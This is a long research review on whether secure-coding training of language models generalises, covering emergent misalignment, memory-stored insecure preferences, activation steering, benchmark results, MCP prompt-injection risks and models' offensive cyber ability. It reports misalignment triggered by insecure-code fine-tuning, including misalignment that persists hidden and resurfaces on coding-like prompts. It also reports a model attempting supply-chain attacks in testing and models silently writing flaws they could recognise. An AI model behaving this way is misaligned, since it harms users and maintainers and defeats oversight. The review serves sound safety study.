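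Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and compared these features before and after fine-tuning. Strengthening one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The same feature also became more active after training on bad advice about health or car maintenance, so it isn't specific to code.

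Other explanations remain open. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable way for a model to fit the training data than misbehaving only on the narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two more possible explanations, the intent that the data imply and properties of the training process. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge and threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also differed greatly between questions, and that they could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

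### Why secure examples need not work the same way

These experiments show that training on narrow coding examples can change a model's behavior well beyond the habit the examples demonstrate. Conversely, training a model on thousands of secure programs might make it more careful in general, including about flaws that nobody has described.

But the harmful answers are evidence of a model's disposition, not of new knowledge about vulnerabilities. GPT-4o could already write secure code, and it probably recognized the vulnerable answers as bad, since correct code did not have the same effect in Wang and colleagues' tests. That recognition depends on earlier knowledge. If the training programs had contained a new class of flaw, the model might well have treated them as ordinary code and inferred no bad intent.

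The controls provide little evidence that training on secure code improves a model's general behavior in the way that insecure code worsens it. Wang and colleagues found no misalignment after training on correct code, but a model that starts out well behaved has little room to improve on questions about harming people. Schreiber and Goldstein report that training on secure code made alignment slightly worse. Neither result shows whether the model became better at avoiding weaknesses missing from its training data.

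A trained disposition can also depend on the situation. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples, which suggested that it was easy to reverse. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by training a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but misalignment returned on two of the eight questions when a system prompt made the conversation look like the original coding data. A preference for secure code might likewise show up mainly on tasks that look like its training examples.

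### Insecure preferences in an assistant's memory

A developer can also push an assistant toward insecure code without training it. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 100 Python tasks covering 45 CWEs, and on 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript.

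Each task came with a weakness that a carelessly written program might contain. The researchers used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to identify the code pattern behind that weakness in an insecure solution, and edited the result by hand. They asked the assistant to remember that the user preferred this pattern "for ease of debugging". In one case, the stored preference was for session numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, which an attacker could easily guess. For each task, the assistant made three attempts in separate sessions, and the researchers deleted the preference before the next task.

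The average vulnerability rate rose for every assistant and language, by between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points. In Python, the generated code also contained more types of weakness:

| Assistant | CWEs found without the preferences | CWEs found with them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39 |
| Gemini | 31 | 37 |
| Qwen | 31 | 36 |
| Grok | 31 | 37 |

The rise from 31 CWEs to as many as 39 means that the assistants followed stored preferences telling them to write five to eight kinds of flaw that they would otherwise have avoided. The design rules out the explanation that a preference for one bad practice spread to others. Each preference encoded the weakness of its own task, and Chen and colleagues counted a CWE only when a program written for one of that CWE's tasks contained it. By then, they had deleted all the earlier preferences.

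Most of the added weaknesses concerned encryption and the settings for secure connections. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants usually write this kind of code safely because public code follows standard practices for it, and that a user's preference can override this default. The result is a warning that safe defaults can be easy to override, but it is not evidence of a general disposition.

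The researchers do report a "generalization effect", but in a narrower sense. When they reworded tasks on which a preference had already led to vulnerable code, the preference still took effect. They also note that one preference could influence different tasks that call for the same coding pattern, such as running a user's text as code with Python's `eval` function. In both cases the assistant repeats the practice it was told to prefer.

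### Shared directions inside models

Behavior alone can't show whether a model has one representation of insecure code or many, so several teams have looked at models' internal states. A model's state at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers average these numbers separately for secure and insecure programs, then subtract one average from the other. The result is called a direction, and adding it to the model's state while it writes is called steering.

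Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, ran the most direct test of whether weaknesses share a direction. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using C functions from before and after a security fix. If $\bar{v}$ is the average state for the vulnerable versions and $\bar{s}$ the average for the fixed ones, the direction is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\bar{v} - \bar{s}}{\lVert \bar{v} - \bar{s} \rVert}$$

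The direction ranks a new pair with states $v_i$ and $s_i$ correctly if the vulnerable version lies further along it, that is, if $(v_i - s_i) \cdot \hat{d} > 0$. Random guessing would be right half the time.

A direction computed from one family of weaknesses also transferred to others. The direction from memory errors correctly ranked 83.9% of pairs involving information disclosure and 80.0% of those involving resource leaks. Transfer was weaker for injection flaws, at 70–75%. If models stored each weakness as an unrelated pattern, these figures should have been close to 50%.

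However, the same approach worked poorly on single programs. Melo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether a program was vulnerable or fixed without seeing its other version. The best score was about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction can rank pairs correctly and still fail on single programs. Suppose one function scores 5.2 along the direction before its fix and 5.0 after, and another scores 2.2 before and 2.0 after. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the first function's fixed version scores far higher than the second one's vulnerable version, so a developer with only one version of a program can't tell from its score whether it is safe.

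The shared direction may also partly capture code changes in general rather than security, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, because every pair consists of code before and after an edit. They had no comparable set of C programs with edits unrelated to security to check this. An early version of the VulnLLM-R detector had a similar problem, in that it learned to recognize signs of a patch.

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) used artificial pairs of secure and insecure programs rather than a before-and-after history. They showed a model both programs and recorded its internal state as it chose one. The resulting directions for security were similar across programming languages, with a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 0.95 for Python and C++ (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). In Llama 3.1, the direction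 for security was almost unrelated to one for working code (0.02), though the overlap was larger in models built for programming.

The researchers also found different clusters for different weaknesses, such as unsafe deserialization and memory errors. In Llama 3.1, these clusters were clearest in later layers than the general direction was, which suggests that the model has both a broad signal and more specific ones. The clusters overlapped, and a simple classifier distinguished four groups with an F1 score of at most 0.72.

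### What happens when researchers change them

Wendlinger and colleagues tested whether a direction that separates secure from insecure code also influences what a model writes. They steered six models with a single direction computed from 50 Python pairs. On CodeGuard+, the share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by 0.9 to 7.5 points. On CWEval, four of the models gained 1.1 to 3.3 points.

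These gains are modest, and some have little to do with security. Llama 3.1 gained 3.2 points on CodeGuard+, mostly because more of its programs worked. Among the working programs, the secure share rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%. Negative steering should have made the results worse, but the share of programs that were both secure and correct rose slightly for Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama. The effect was much clearer for Mistral, where that share rose from 44.2% to 48.7% with positive steering and fell to 37.1% with negative steering.

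Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, instead computed a separate direction for each of five weaknesses. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written. A classifier could tell safe from vulnerable code for every weakness, but the information was in different parts of the model. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads (small components that move information between tokens), 960 carried a usable signal for improper certificate validation (CWE-295) and none did for path traversal (CWE-22).

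They then switched off individual heads and measured whether the model became less likely to prefer the safe program. For every weakness, the correlation between the heads' ranking by clarity of security signal and their ranking by influence on this preference was close to zero. A classifier can therefore find a security signal that plays little part in what the model writes.

The table shows the share of programs with the tested weakness. Steering used the most influential heads, and the fine-tuned model had trained on 5,000 secure and correct programs covering all five weaknesses.

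| Weakness | Original model | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32.9% | 25.7% | 27.1% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 54.9% | 70.6% | 17.6% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 51.0% | 47.1% | 33.3% |
| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | 5.9% | 19.6% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |

Steering clearly changed the security of the output for some weaknesses, but it made little difference for path traversal and certificate validation. When Yan and Yao added a second direction for correctness, none of the deserialization programs were vulnerable and 94.1% were correct. They chose the best settings on the same tasks they used for testing, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

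The fine-tuning results are more surprising. If secure examples had strengthened one general disposition, all five rates should have fallen. Two rose, even though the training data included secure programs for both weaknesses. Each weakness had only 51 test tasks, and the rise in certificate errors amounts to seven programs, but the pattern fits the uneven results of SafeCoder and Tree-like Self-Play.

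Yan and Yao also noticed that steering worked best where the repairs resembled each other. In about 71% of the deserialization pairs, the safe program replaced a dangerous function with a safer one. More than half of the path traversal pairs had no clear type of repair. This suggests that steering may rely on familiar substitutions rather than an understanding of what an attacker could do, though the comparison covers only five weaknesses.

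Security hints in the prompt seem to work through yet another mechanism. When they turned a vulnerable program into a safe one, they changed the state of the most influential head in a direction almost perpendicular to the steering direction. Yan and Yao measured this at only one head per weakness, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training, prompting and steering all act on a single internal mechanism.

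### Willingness and recognition

Several of these results suggest that models recognize more flaws than they avoid. Wendlinger and colleagues write that models are "often aware of vulnerabilities" while producing them, because a model's state moves toward the insecure end of the direction at the risky words. In their example, this happens when a program hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated function. "Aware" is a strong word, since the measurement shows that the model internally distinguishes insecure code from secure code, but not that it has worked out the danger.

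The memory study provides behavioral evidence. Chen and colleagues gave the stored preferences to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked which parts might lead to insecure code. GPT-4o identified all 29 risky preferences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all 28. Both models had followed these preferences when writing programs. But the test contained only risky preferences, so a model that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

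Comparing how often the model warns users avoids that problem. ChatGPT warned the user of vulnerabilities in 27.6% of its vulnerable programs when a preference was stored in memory, and in 67.4% when the same preference was in the user's prompt, although its programs were vulnerable about as often. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the difference must come from whether it applied or mentioned that knowledge.

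Preference training and steering can both narrow this gap, because they make a model act more often on distinctions it already draws. The model may not draw such a distinction for a novel class. Researchers compute a steering direction from pairs of programs already labeled secure and insecure. If the model's state is the same for a safe program and one with an undescribed flaw, steering has no difference to amplify. The transfer that Melo and colleagues found offers some hope that a new flaw might resemble old ones closely enough for the model to detect it, but all the vulnerability families they tested were well documented before the models were trained. A cautious disposition could still prevent some new flaws that the model doesn't recognize, just as a strict list of permitted names would have prevented prototype pollution.

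## How current models handle recently named vulnerability classes

In late 2026, leading models usually write code that works. Most of it is also secure on short tasks, but most is insecure on larger tasks built from real vulnerabilities. Newer models do better than older ones on average, though not on every weakness. Results on recently named classes such as prompt injection could show more than these averages do about whether training transfers to new classes, but very little published evidence covers whether models guard against them without being asked.

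### How often working code is secure

The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that work but are insecure varies widely with the task. Two teams tested the model in 2026 with prompts that didn't mention security. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found that 13% of its programs on CWEval worked but were insecure, while Wu and colleagues found that 64% did on LSCBench. A typical CWEval task takes about ten lines of code, whereas LSCBench tasks average from about 155 lines for the smallest kind to about 4,120 for the largest. Wu and colleagues also favored vulnerabilities whose repairs had changed many files and lines, so their figures describe difficult cases rather than everyday programming.

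Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models on LSCBench, writing working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. The other five did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. Five of the six models passed the functional tests on about 90% of tasks, so a user who checked only that the code worked would usually have accepted vulnerable code.

Each LSCBench vulnerability appears in three tasks of different sizes. The best model handled all three securely for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. We would expect about 2% if a model succeeded at random on a quarter of the tasks, so models avoid some vulnerabilities fairly consistently.

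Results also vary widely across other tests. Al Mamun and Uddin report that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at their 48 tasks. Guo and colleagues report that an agent running the older Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the feature requests in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%.

Models may have done poorly on LSCBench partly because they had memorized the original code. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including its vulnerability. Models did at least as well on the largest tasks as on the smallest. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most between the two, and nearly a third of its programs for the largest tasks both worked and were secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that models tend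 to recreate the original code when they fill a gap in existing code, but can choose their own design when they write a whole module.

These defaults matter more as people review less code. Guo and colleagues cite figures showing that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) in March 2026 and over 40% in September 2026. In popular projects, 58.2% of agent-written pull requests received no explicit review.

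### Whether newer models do better

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three successive releases from each of seven model families, collecting 100 programs per model for each of CWEval's 119 tasks. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first did, but none came close to making all its working code secure.

The researchers focus on the share of all programs that work but are insecure, which can hide an improvement. For Google's flagships, this share fell only from about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%.

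OpenAI's models improved most between GPT-4o and GPT-5, when the share of working but insecure programs fell by about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, released almost a year after GPT-5, was about 3 points worse. Security has tended to improve along with coding ability, but not with every release.

CWEval has been public since 2025, so the newest models may have trained on its tasks or solutions. They probably have not memorized the whole benchmark, since they still fail some tasks almost every time, but familiarity with it may explain part of the improvement.

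### Which weaknesses lag

The LSCBench results vary widely by type of weakness. The table gives the share of attempts, across all six models, that produced working and secure code.

| Type of weakness | Working and secure | What the programmer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | Checks on bounds and pointers |
| Files and paths | 24.3% | Keeping file names inside the permitted folder |
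| Injection | 23.9% | Keeping outside text separate from commands |
| Deserialization | 19.0% | Restricting what the data can create |
| Access control | 18.3% | Who may do what |
| Input validation | 14.6% | Which inputs to reject |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% | Which addresses to refuse |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Which data to withhold |

The last two rows amount to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Wu and colleagues conclude that models write secure code mainly as a side effect of writing good code, because a careful programmer checks array bounds anyway. Deciding which data to withhold, however, requires thinking about who will use the program. Results within the injection row varied widely. About a third of attempts avoided operating-system command injection, usually by passing the command's arguments as a list, but almost none avoided code injection.

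Unstated policy is a less obvious explanation for the weaknesses that models handle relatively poorly on CWEval. In log injection (CWE-117), a program writes a user's text to a log without removing line breaks, so the user can forge entries. Almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested left this flaw in nearly all its working programs. Most did the same with HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which line breaks in a user's text let an attacker add to the header of a web response.

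OpenAI's newest models avoided XPath injection but not log injection. Both flaws let a user's text change the structure of a query or log, so a model that had learned to prevent this in general should have avoided both. Public code often writes messages to a log without cleaning them, so the models seem more likely to have learned separate habits for queries and logs than to have treated forged log entries as a minor risk.

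Another CWEval weakness shows how a library can make a model seem better at writing secure code than it is. Websites often identify users with signed tokens, and a program must check the signature using a trusted algorithm. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C left this check too permissive (CWE-347), compared with only 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will read a token, so nearly all the Python programs named one. The insecure programs in the other languages checked the signature with the key but accepted several algorithms. A model that had learned why the choice of algorithm matters should have restricted it in Go as well.

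More capable models can also introduce flaws that earlier ones avoided. For one task, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that searched for a user's text literally. Code from their newest flagships treated the text as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that together take enormous computing time to process (CWE-400). OpenAI's newest models also did worse than GPT-4o on out-of-bounds reads, one of the best-documented weaknesses in the catalog.

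### Prompt injection and agent connectors

All of these weaknesses were known before the models were trained. Prompt injection, named in September 2022, would be a more revealing test. No published study appears to have measured how often models guard against it without being reminded when they build applications that use other language models.

The closest evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP gives applications built on language models a standard way to connect to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server describes its tools to the model in ordinary language, carries out the model's requests and returns the results for the model to read.

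*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) separates three kinds of danger: design flaws in the protocol that let an attacker hijack the agent, ordinary web vulnerabilities in the servers, and attacks through the software supply chain. The design flaws come closest to a new class. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains that an attacker who controls a tool's description can influence what the model does even if the server's code has no flaw. Developers had assumed that a description would only tell the model about the tool. This route of attack is new, but anyone who understood prompt injection in 2022 already had reason to distrust outside text that a model reads.

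*Exposed by Design* (2026) makes the stronger claim that some flaws are native to MCP rather than adapted from established classes. One example is path traversal through a cursor, the marker a server issues so that a client can request the next page of a long list. Security tools may well overlook cursors as a route for attack. But path traversal is an old weakness, and a programmer who distrusted all client input would check the cursor too.

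Many of the problems found in MCP servers are missing security controls. *Exposed by Design* found that 91.8% of the servers it tested by interacting with them had no OAuth, a standard system for authorizing access. It also found 687 tools that could run operating-system commands without any access control. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers from six public registries, and their analysis tool identified 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) also found exploitable weaknesses in many open-source servers.

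These surveys measure the state of MCP servers, not the behavior of any models that helped write them. A high rate of missing access controls could come from insecure model suggestions, developers who removed protections for convenience, or experiments accidentally left online. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between two measurements about 72 hours apart, so many were probably short-lived projects.

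*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines applications that AI agents built from users' descriptions, often with little human review. It notes that agents decide on their own which parts of a program to trust, and that vulnerabilities can come from these decisions as well as from individual lines of code. In one case, broken access control, another old weakness, exposed a large amount of customer information on a health-care provider's platform. Trust decisions are also central to prompt injection, so the case gives some reason to expect agent-built applications to be vulnerable to it, but doesn't measure how vulnerable they are.

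### Which classes were new to which models

Even a direct study of prompt injection would not test how current models handle a new class of vulnerability, because the attack was public long before their training data ended. The table compares the dates, using the training cutoffs listed by Dozono and colleagues for the first three models and the release dates given by Santos de Moura and colleagues for the others. A release date shows only the latest time at which the training data could have ended.

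| Model | End of training data | Prompt injection, named September 2022 | Flaws specific to MCP, released November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | Already public | Novel |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | Already public | Novel |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | Already public | Novel |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before late March 2025 | Almost certainly public | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 | Before August 2025 | Almost certainly public | Uncertain |
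| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before late February 2026 | Almost certainly public | Uncertain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before July 2026 | Almost certainly public | Uncertain |

The training data of the first three models ended before MCP existed, so they could not have read about its flaws. But calling these flaws "novel" overstates how new they are, since they are mostly prompt injection or missing access control in a new setting. A model could avoid them by applying what it had read about the older versions. This would be real transfer to an unfamiliar technology, though less than transfer to an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

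The training data of the three older models ended after prompt injection got its name but before MITRE published an entry for it. If one of these models guarded against the attack, it could have learned to from blog posts or by generalizing from another weakness, and the code it wrote would not show which.

Slopsquatting has the same problem, since people described it before it had a name. No published study appears to isolate a vulnerability class that was new to the model writing the code.

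### Models that find unknown flaws

There is much more evidence that models can find flaws nobody had reported. In June 2026, Muncaster reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that British government departments had found over 400 vulnerabilities while testing frontier models. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers, in browsers and operating systems.

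The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

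AISI credits both models with original security research. It ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions limit what we can conclude from the result about attacks on real companies, but they matter less for this report's question, because the models still had to find routes that the network's designers had not intended.

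Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

### New flaws and new classes

A previously unknown flaw is usually a new instance of a known class, such as a use-after-free error in a browser. Finding it can take great skill, especially in code that experts have searched for years. But a model can look for a kind of mistake described thousands of times in its training data.

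A vulnerability class is new only if existing descriptions don't cover its cause. Request smuggling, for example, gave people a reason to examine many websites whose individual programs had seemed sound. An unplanned route through a network doesn't need a new cause, because an attacker can combine several familiar weaknesses in a way the designers overlooked.

The usual measures of progress do not distinguish new flaws in known classes from new classes of vulnerability. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets. It could meet either condition using only known classes of vulnerability.

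There appears to be no documented case of a model discovering a new vulnerability class. This is weak evidence that models cannot do so, because companies often withhold details of a flaw until developers have repaired it, and people may need to see several similar cases before they recognize a common cause. Someone could also file a model's finding under the nearest existing CWE entry, much as Barton Miller's team treated a format string flaw as a reliability problem.

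### Why finding flaws differs from avoiding them

A model that searches for vulnerabilities needs to find only one, and a crash or a successful login often confirms that an attack worked. A model that writes a program has to avoid every flaw, and an insecure program usually gives no sign that anything is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% on Irregular's individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 24.7% of its LSCBench programs were both working and secure. The two percentages measure different things, but they show that a model can be strong at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and weak at writing working, secure programs.

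A model that can repair a flaw may still repeat it later. The three agents that Guo and colleagues studied repaired 85.7% of their insecure programs when shown the failing security tests. In a new session, they made a mistake with the same CWE in 26.7% of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure. None of the agents had saved the lesson unprompted.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on current models. The researchers removed sections of code from five C and C++ projects and asked agents to write the missing parts. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure. The task and the information needed to do it safely were the same in both.

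All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code much less often when similar code in the codebase was insecure, with drops of 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one example, it included a bounds check when a similar function in another file had one, and omitted the check when that function did not. With a general security reminder, its score rose to 100% when the similar code was secure, but only to 68% when that code was insecure.

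Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the specific flaw in 75.8% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. While writing the code, however, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned the user about the flaw in only 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and the other two models had never done so. When asked why they had written the code that way, the models answered in about three-quarters of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project.

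The review figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers asked only about vulnerable programs. The models' explanations may not describe how they made their choices, but the difference in results between the two versions of each task is strong evidence that the surrounding code influenced their choices.

In a separate experiment with web applications, agents mostly copied the particular weaknesses they saw. Insecure examples lowered security when the new program could contain the same type of flaw, but otherwise had a small and inconsistent effect. There was little sign that they made the agents' code less secure in general.

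A model that looks to similar code for guidance would have particular trouble with a novel class of vulnerability. Existing projects would rarely contain a defense against it, because their developers would not have known they needed one. The model would then find many insecure examples and few secure ones, even if it could have recognized the danger in the finished program.

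## Which published evaluations can separate judgment from pattern matching

Sun and colleagues used two versions of each task that differed in only one respect, so they could show that models follow the surrounding code. Most evaluations of security training also try to change only one thing. In each of the six common designs, a model that matches patterns should produce different results from one with transferable judgment. None of the designs rules out every other explanation, and the results also depend on who or what decides whether a program is secure.

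| What researchers do | What stays the same | Pattern matching predicts | Judgment predicts | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave single CWEs out of training | Training method and kind of task | Gains only where a trained repair also fits | Gains on unrelated weaknesses too | Related CWEs may remain in training, and pretraining covered the rest |
| Leave out a whole branch | Training method and kind of task | Little or no gain | Gains across branches | Training may only remind the model to use what it knows |
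| Split flaws by date | Kind of task and weakness | Worse results on later flaws | Similar results | Later flaws mostly belong to old classes and may be harder |
| Switch programming language | The weakness, and often the task | Gains only where names or syntax match | Gains wherever the flaw can occur | Libraries differ in what they make safe by default |
| Pair vulnerable code with its fix | Purpose and most of the text | Same verdict on both versions, or a preference for the more careful-looking one | Correct verdict on each | The model may have read the fix |
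| Rewrite code without changing its behavior | What the program does | Verdicts change | Verdicts stay the same | A broad enough habit would also survive the rewrite |

### Leaving out a weakness or a whole branch

SVEN, SafeCoder, DiSCo and Tree-like Self-Play all left individual CWEs out of training. Failure to improve on these held-out weaknesses is easier to interpret than improvement, which could come from a related CWE in the training data. When a model does no better, as happened with most of SafeCoder's models, the training neither taught it judgment nor did much to make it use knowledge it already had.

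That explanation is less likely when researchers leave a whole branch out of training. In *SecPI*, Wang and colleagues sorted weaknesses by hand into two groups, 27 related to injection and 15 related to memory safety. They trained the reasoning model QwQ-32B on problems from one group and tested it on tasks from the other, excluding any training problem that also involved the test group. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training answers, following a prompt to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and then check and revise it. QwQ learned to produce the same kind of reasoning without the prompt.

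Training QwQ on either injection or memory safety improved its scores on the other. After training on injection, its two scores on memory-safety tasks rose from 64.4% to 73.3% and from 25.3% to 51.3%. After training on memory safety, its two scores on injection tasks rose from 64.5% to 89.3% and from 29.5% to 68.8%. The paper labels the higher of the two scores as the percentage of all programs that worked and were secure, and the lower as the percentage of working programs that were secure. The labels are probably switched, because the first percentage can never exceed the second, but the gains are substantial either way.

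The two groups are also quite different. All the training problems were in Python, where programs rarely read or write outside a buffer. The memory group therefore probably consisted largely of problems such as allocating too much memory, and fixing those would not prevent SQL injection.

But two other results suggest that QwQ mostly learned to apply knowledge it already had. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with ordinary programming problems that their filter had judged irrelevant to security, keeping the same prompt for DeepSeek-R1. The secure share of working programs on CWEval still rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for the security-related problems. The original QwQ also did nearly as well as the trained model when it received the detailed prompt directly. QwQ wrote code that was both working and secure in 48.2% of attempts with neither the prompt nor the training, 60.7%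 with the prompt and 62.2% after training.

The training answers probably also mentioned held-out weaknesses. In the paper's example answer, the model names one CWE as relevant and dismisses another as probably not applicable. Training on an injection problem could therefore have taught QwQ to check for memory errors.

QwQ may have learned something between pattern matching and judgment: to go through the catalog from memory and consider whether each entry applies, which takes some judgment. This would produce gains across branches, but it would help less with a novel class of vulnerability, because the catalog would have no entry for it.

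### Splitting by date and switching languages

Researchers split tests by date to find out whether a model has memorized particular vulnerabilities. Dozono and colleagues' split did not match their models' training cutoffs. Wang and colleagues point out that their models' training data ended before CWEval and BaxBench appeared, so the models could not have memorized the tasks. But both benchmarks test weaknesses that had been public for years, so even a clean split does not rule out that the models memorized advice on avoiding them.

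Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that the older benchmarks SecurityEval and CodeSecEval draw on public sources that may overlap with pretraining data. A model could therefore score well on them by recalling examples from training.

Switching languages tests whether a model learned more than function names. Wang and colleagues' training set contained only Python, yet all four of their models improved on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. The share of programs that worked and were secure rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points. CWEval suits this comparison because Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) translated many of its tasks from one language to another, so the assignment stays the same.

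A gain of this kind is good evidence against the shallowest pattern matching, but the weakness itself is still familiar to the model. Scores can also differ between languages because of their libraries, as they did for signed tokens. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, for 27 of 32 models, the share of working programs that were insecure was highest in C, so moving a test from Python to C would usually make it harder.

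### Pairs and rewrites

A model can't succeed just by recognizing what kind of program it is reading when it must compare versions from before and after a fix. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 models such pairs and asked which version they preferred, without mentioning security. The test used 500 functions in C and C++ and 500 in Java. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Asking for the more secure version raised the averages by only 0.02 to 0.03.

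Damie and colleagues argue that a model that can't pick out the secure version is unlikely to write it. A low score is therefore a bad sign, but a high one is harder to interpret. Many fixes add a check, as in their example of a null pointer error, so a model that prefers code with more checks would score well. The models may also have seen the repaired functions in training, since they come from public projects.

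A forced choice also hides a model's tendency to call everything vulnerable. Hu and colleagues exposed this tendency by asking for a separate verdict on each version.

A rewriting test changes a program's text but keeps its behavior, so a model that has worked out what the program does should give the same answer. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that renamed variables or inserted dead code (code that has no effect) to make models accept vulnerable programs as safe.

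One set of tests of SVEN and SafeCoder changed the comments in a prompt but not the program. Rewording the comments as a beginner's questions lowered SVEN's security rate by about 9 points from 93.7% and SafeCoder's by 2.7 points from 89.0%. Cutting the comments down to a single one lowered SafeCoder's rate by 2.2 points. These small drops suggest that SafeCoder does not depend heavily on exact wording.

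The largest drops, 13.1 points for SVEN and 8.4 for SafeCoder, came from reversing security advice, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". This is weak evidence about judgment, because the reversal changes the request, and a model that fully understood the danger might still do what the user said. Reversing the advice also unexpectedly raised the security rate with SVEN's insecure prefix from 35.2% to 46.3%. The unfamiliar wording may have weakened the effect of both the secure and insecure prefixes.

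The dead-code results are equally hard to interpret. Tessa and colleagues tested PromSec, a system that repairs code by repeatedly improving the prompt, after adding dead code to the programs it had to fix. Its security rate rose from 88% to as much as 98%. They suggest that the dead code triggered extra rounds of repair, but they also doubt the score because it came from a single static analyzer, Bandit.

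### What each kind of judge can detect

Damie and colleagues list the methods of 15 other secure-coding benchmarks, ten of which use a static analyzer for at least part of the verdict. Static analyzers have no rules for a novel class of vulnerability, so they would usually pass every program, and models would score close to 100% with or without good judgment.

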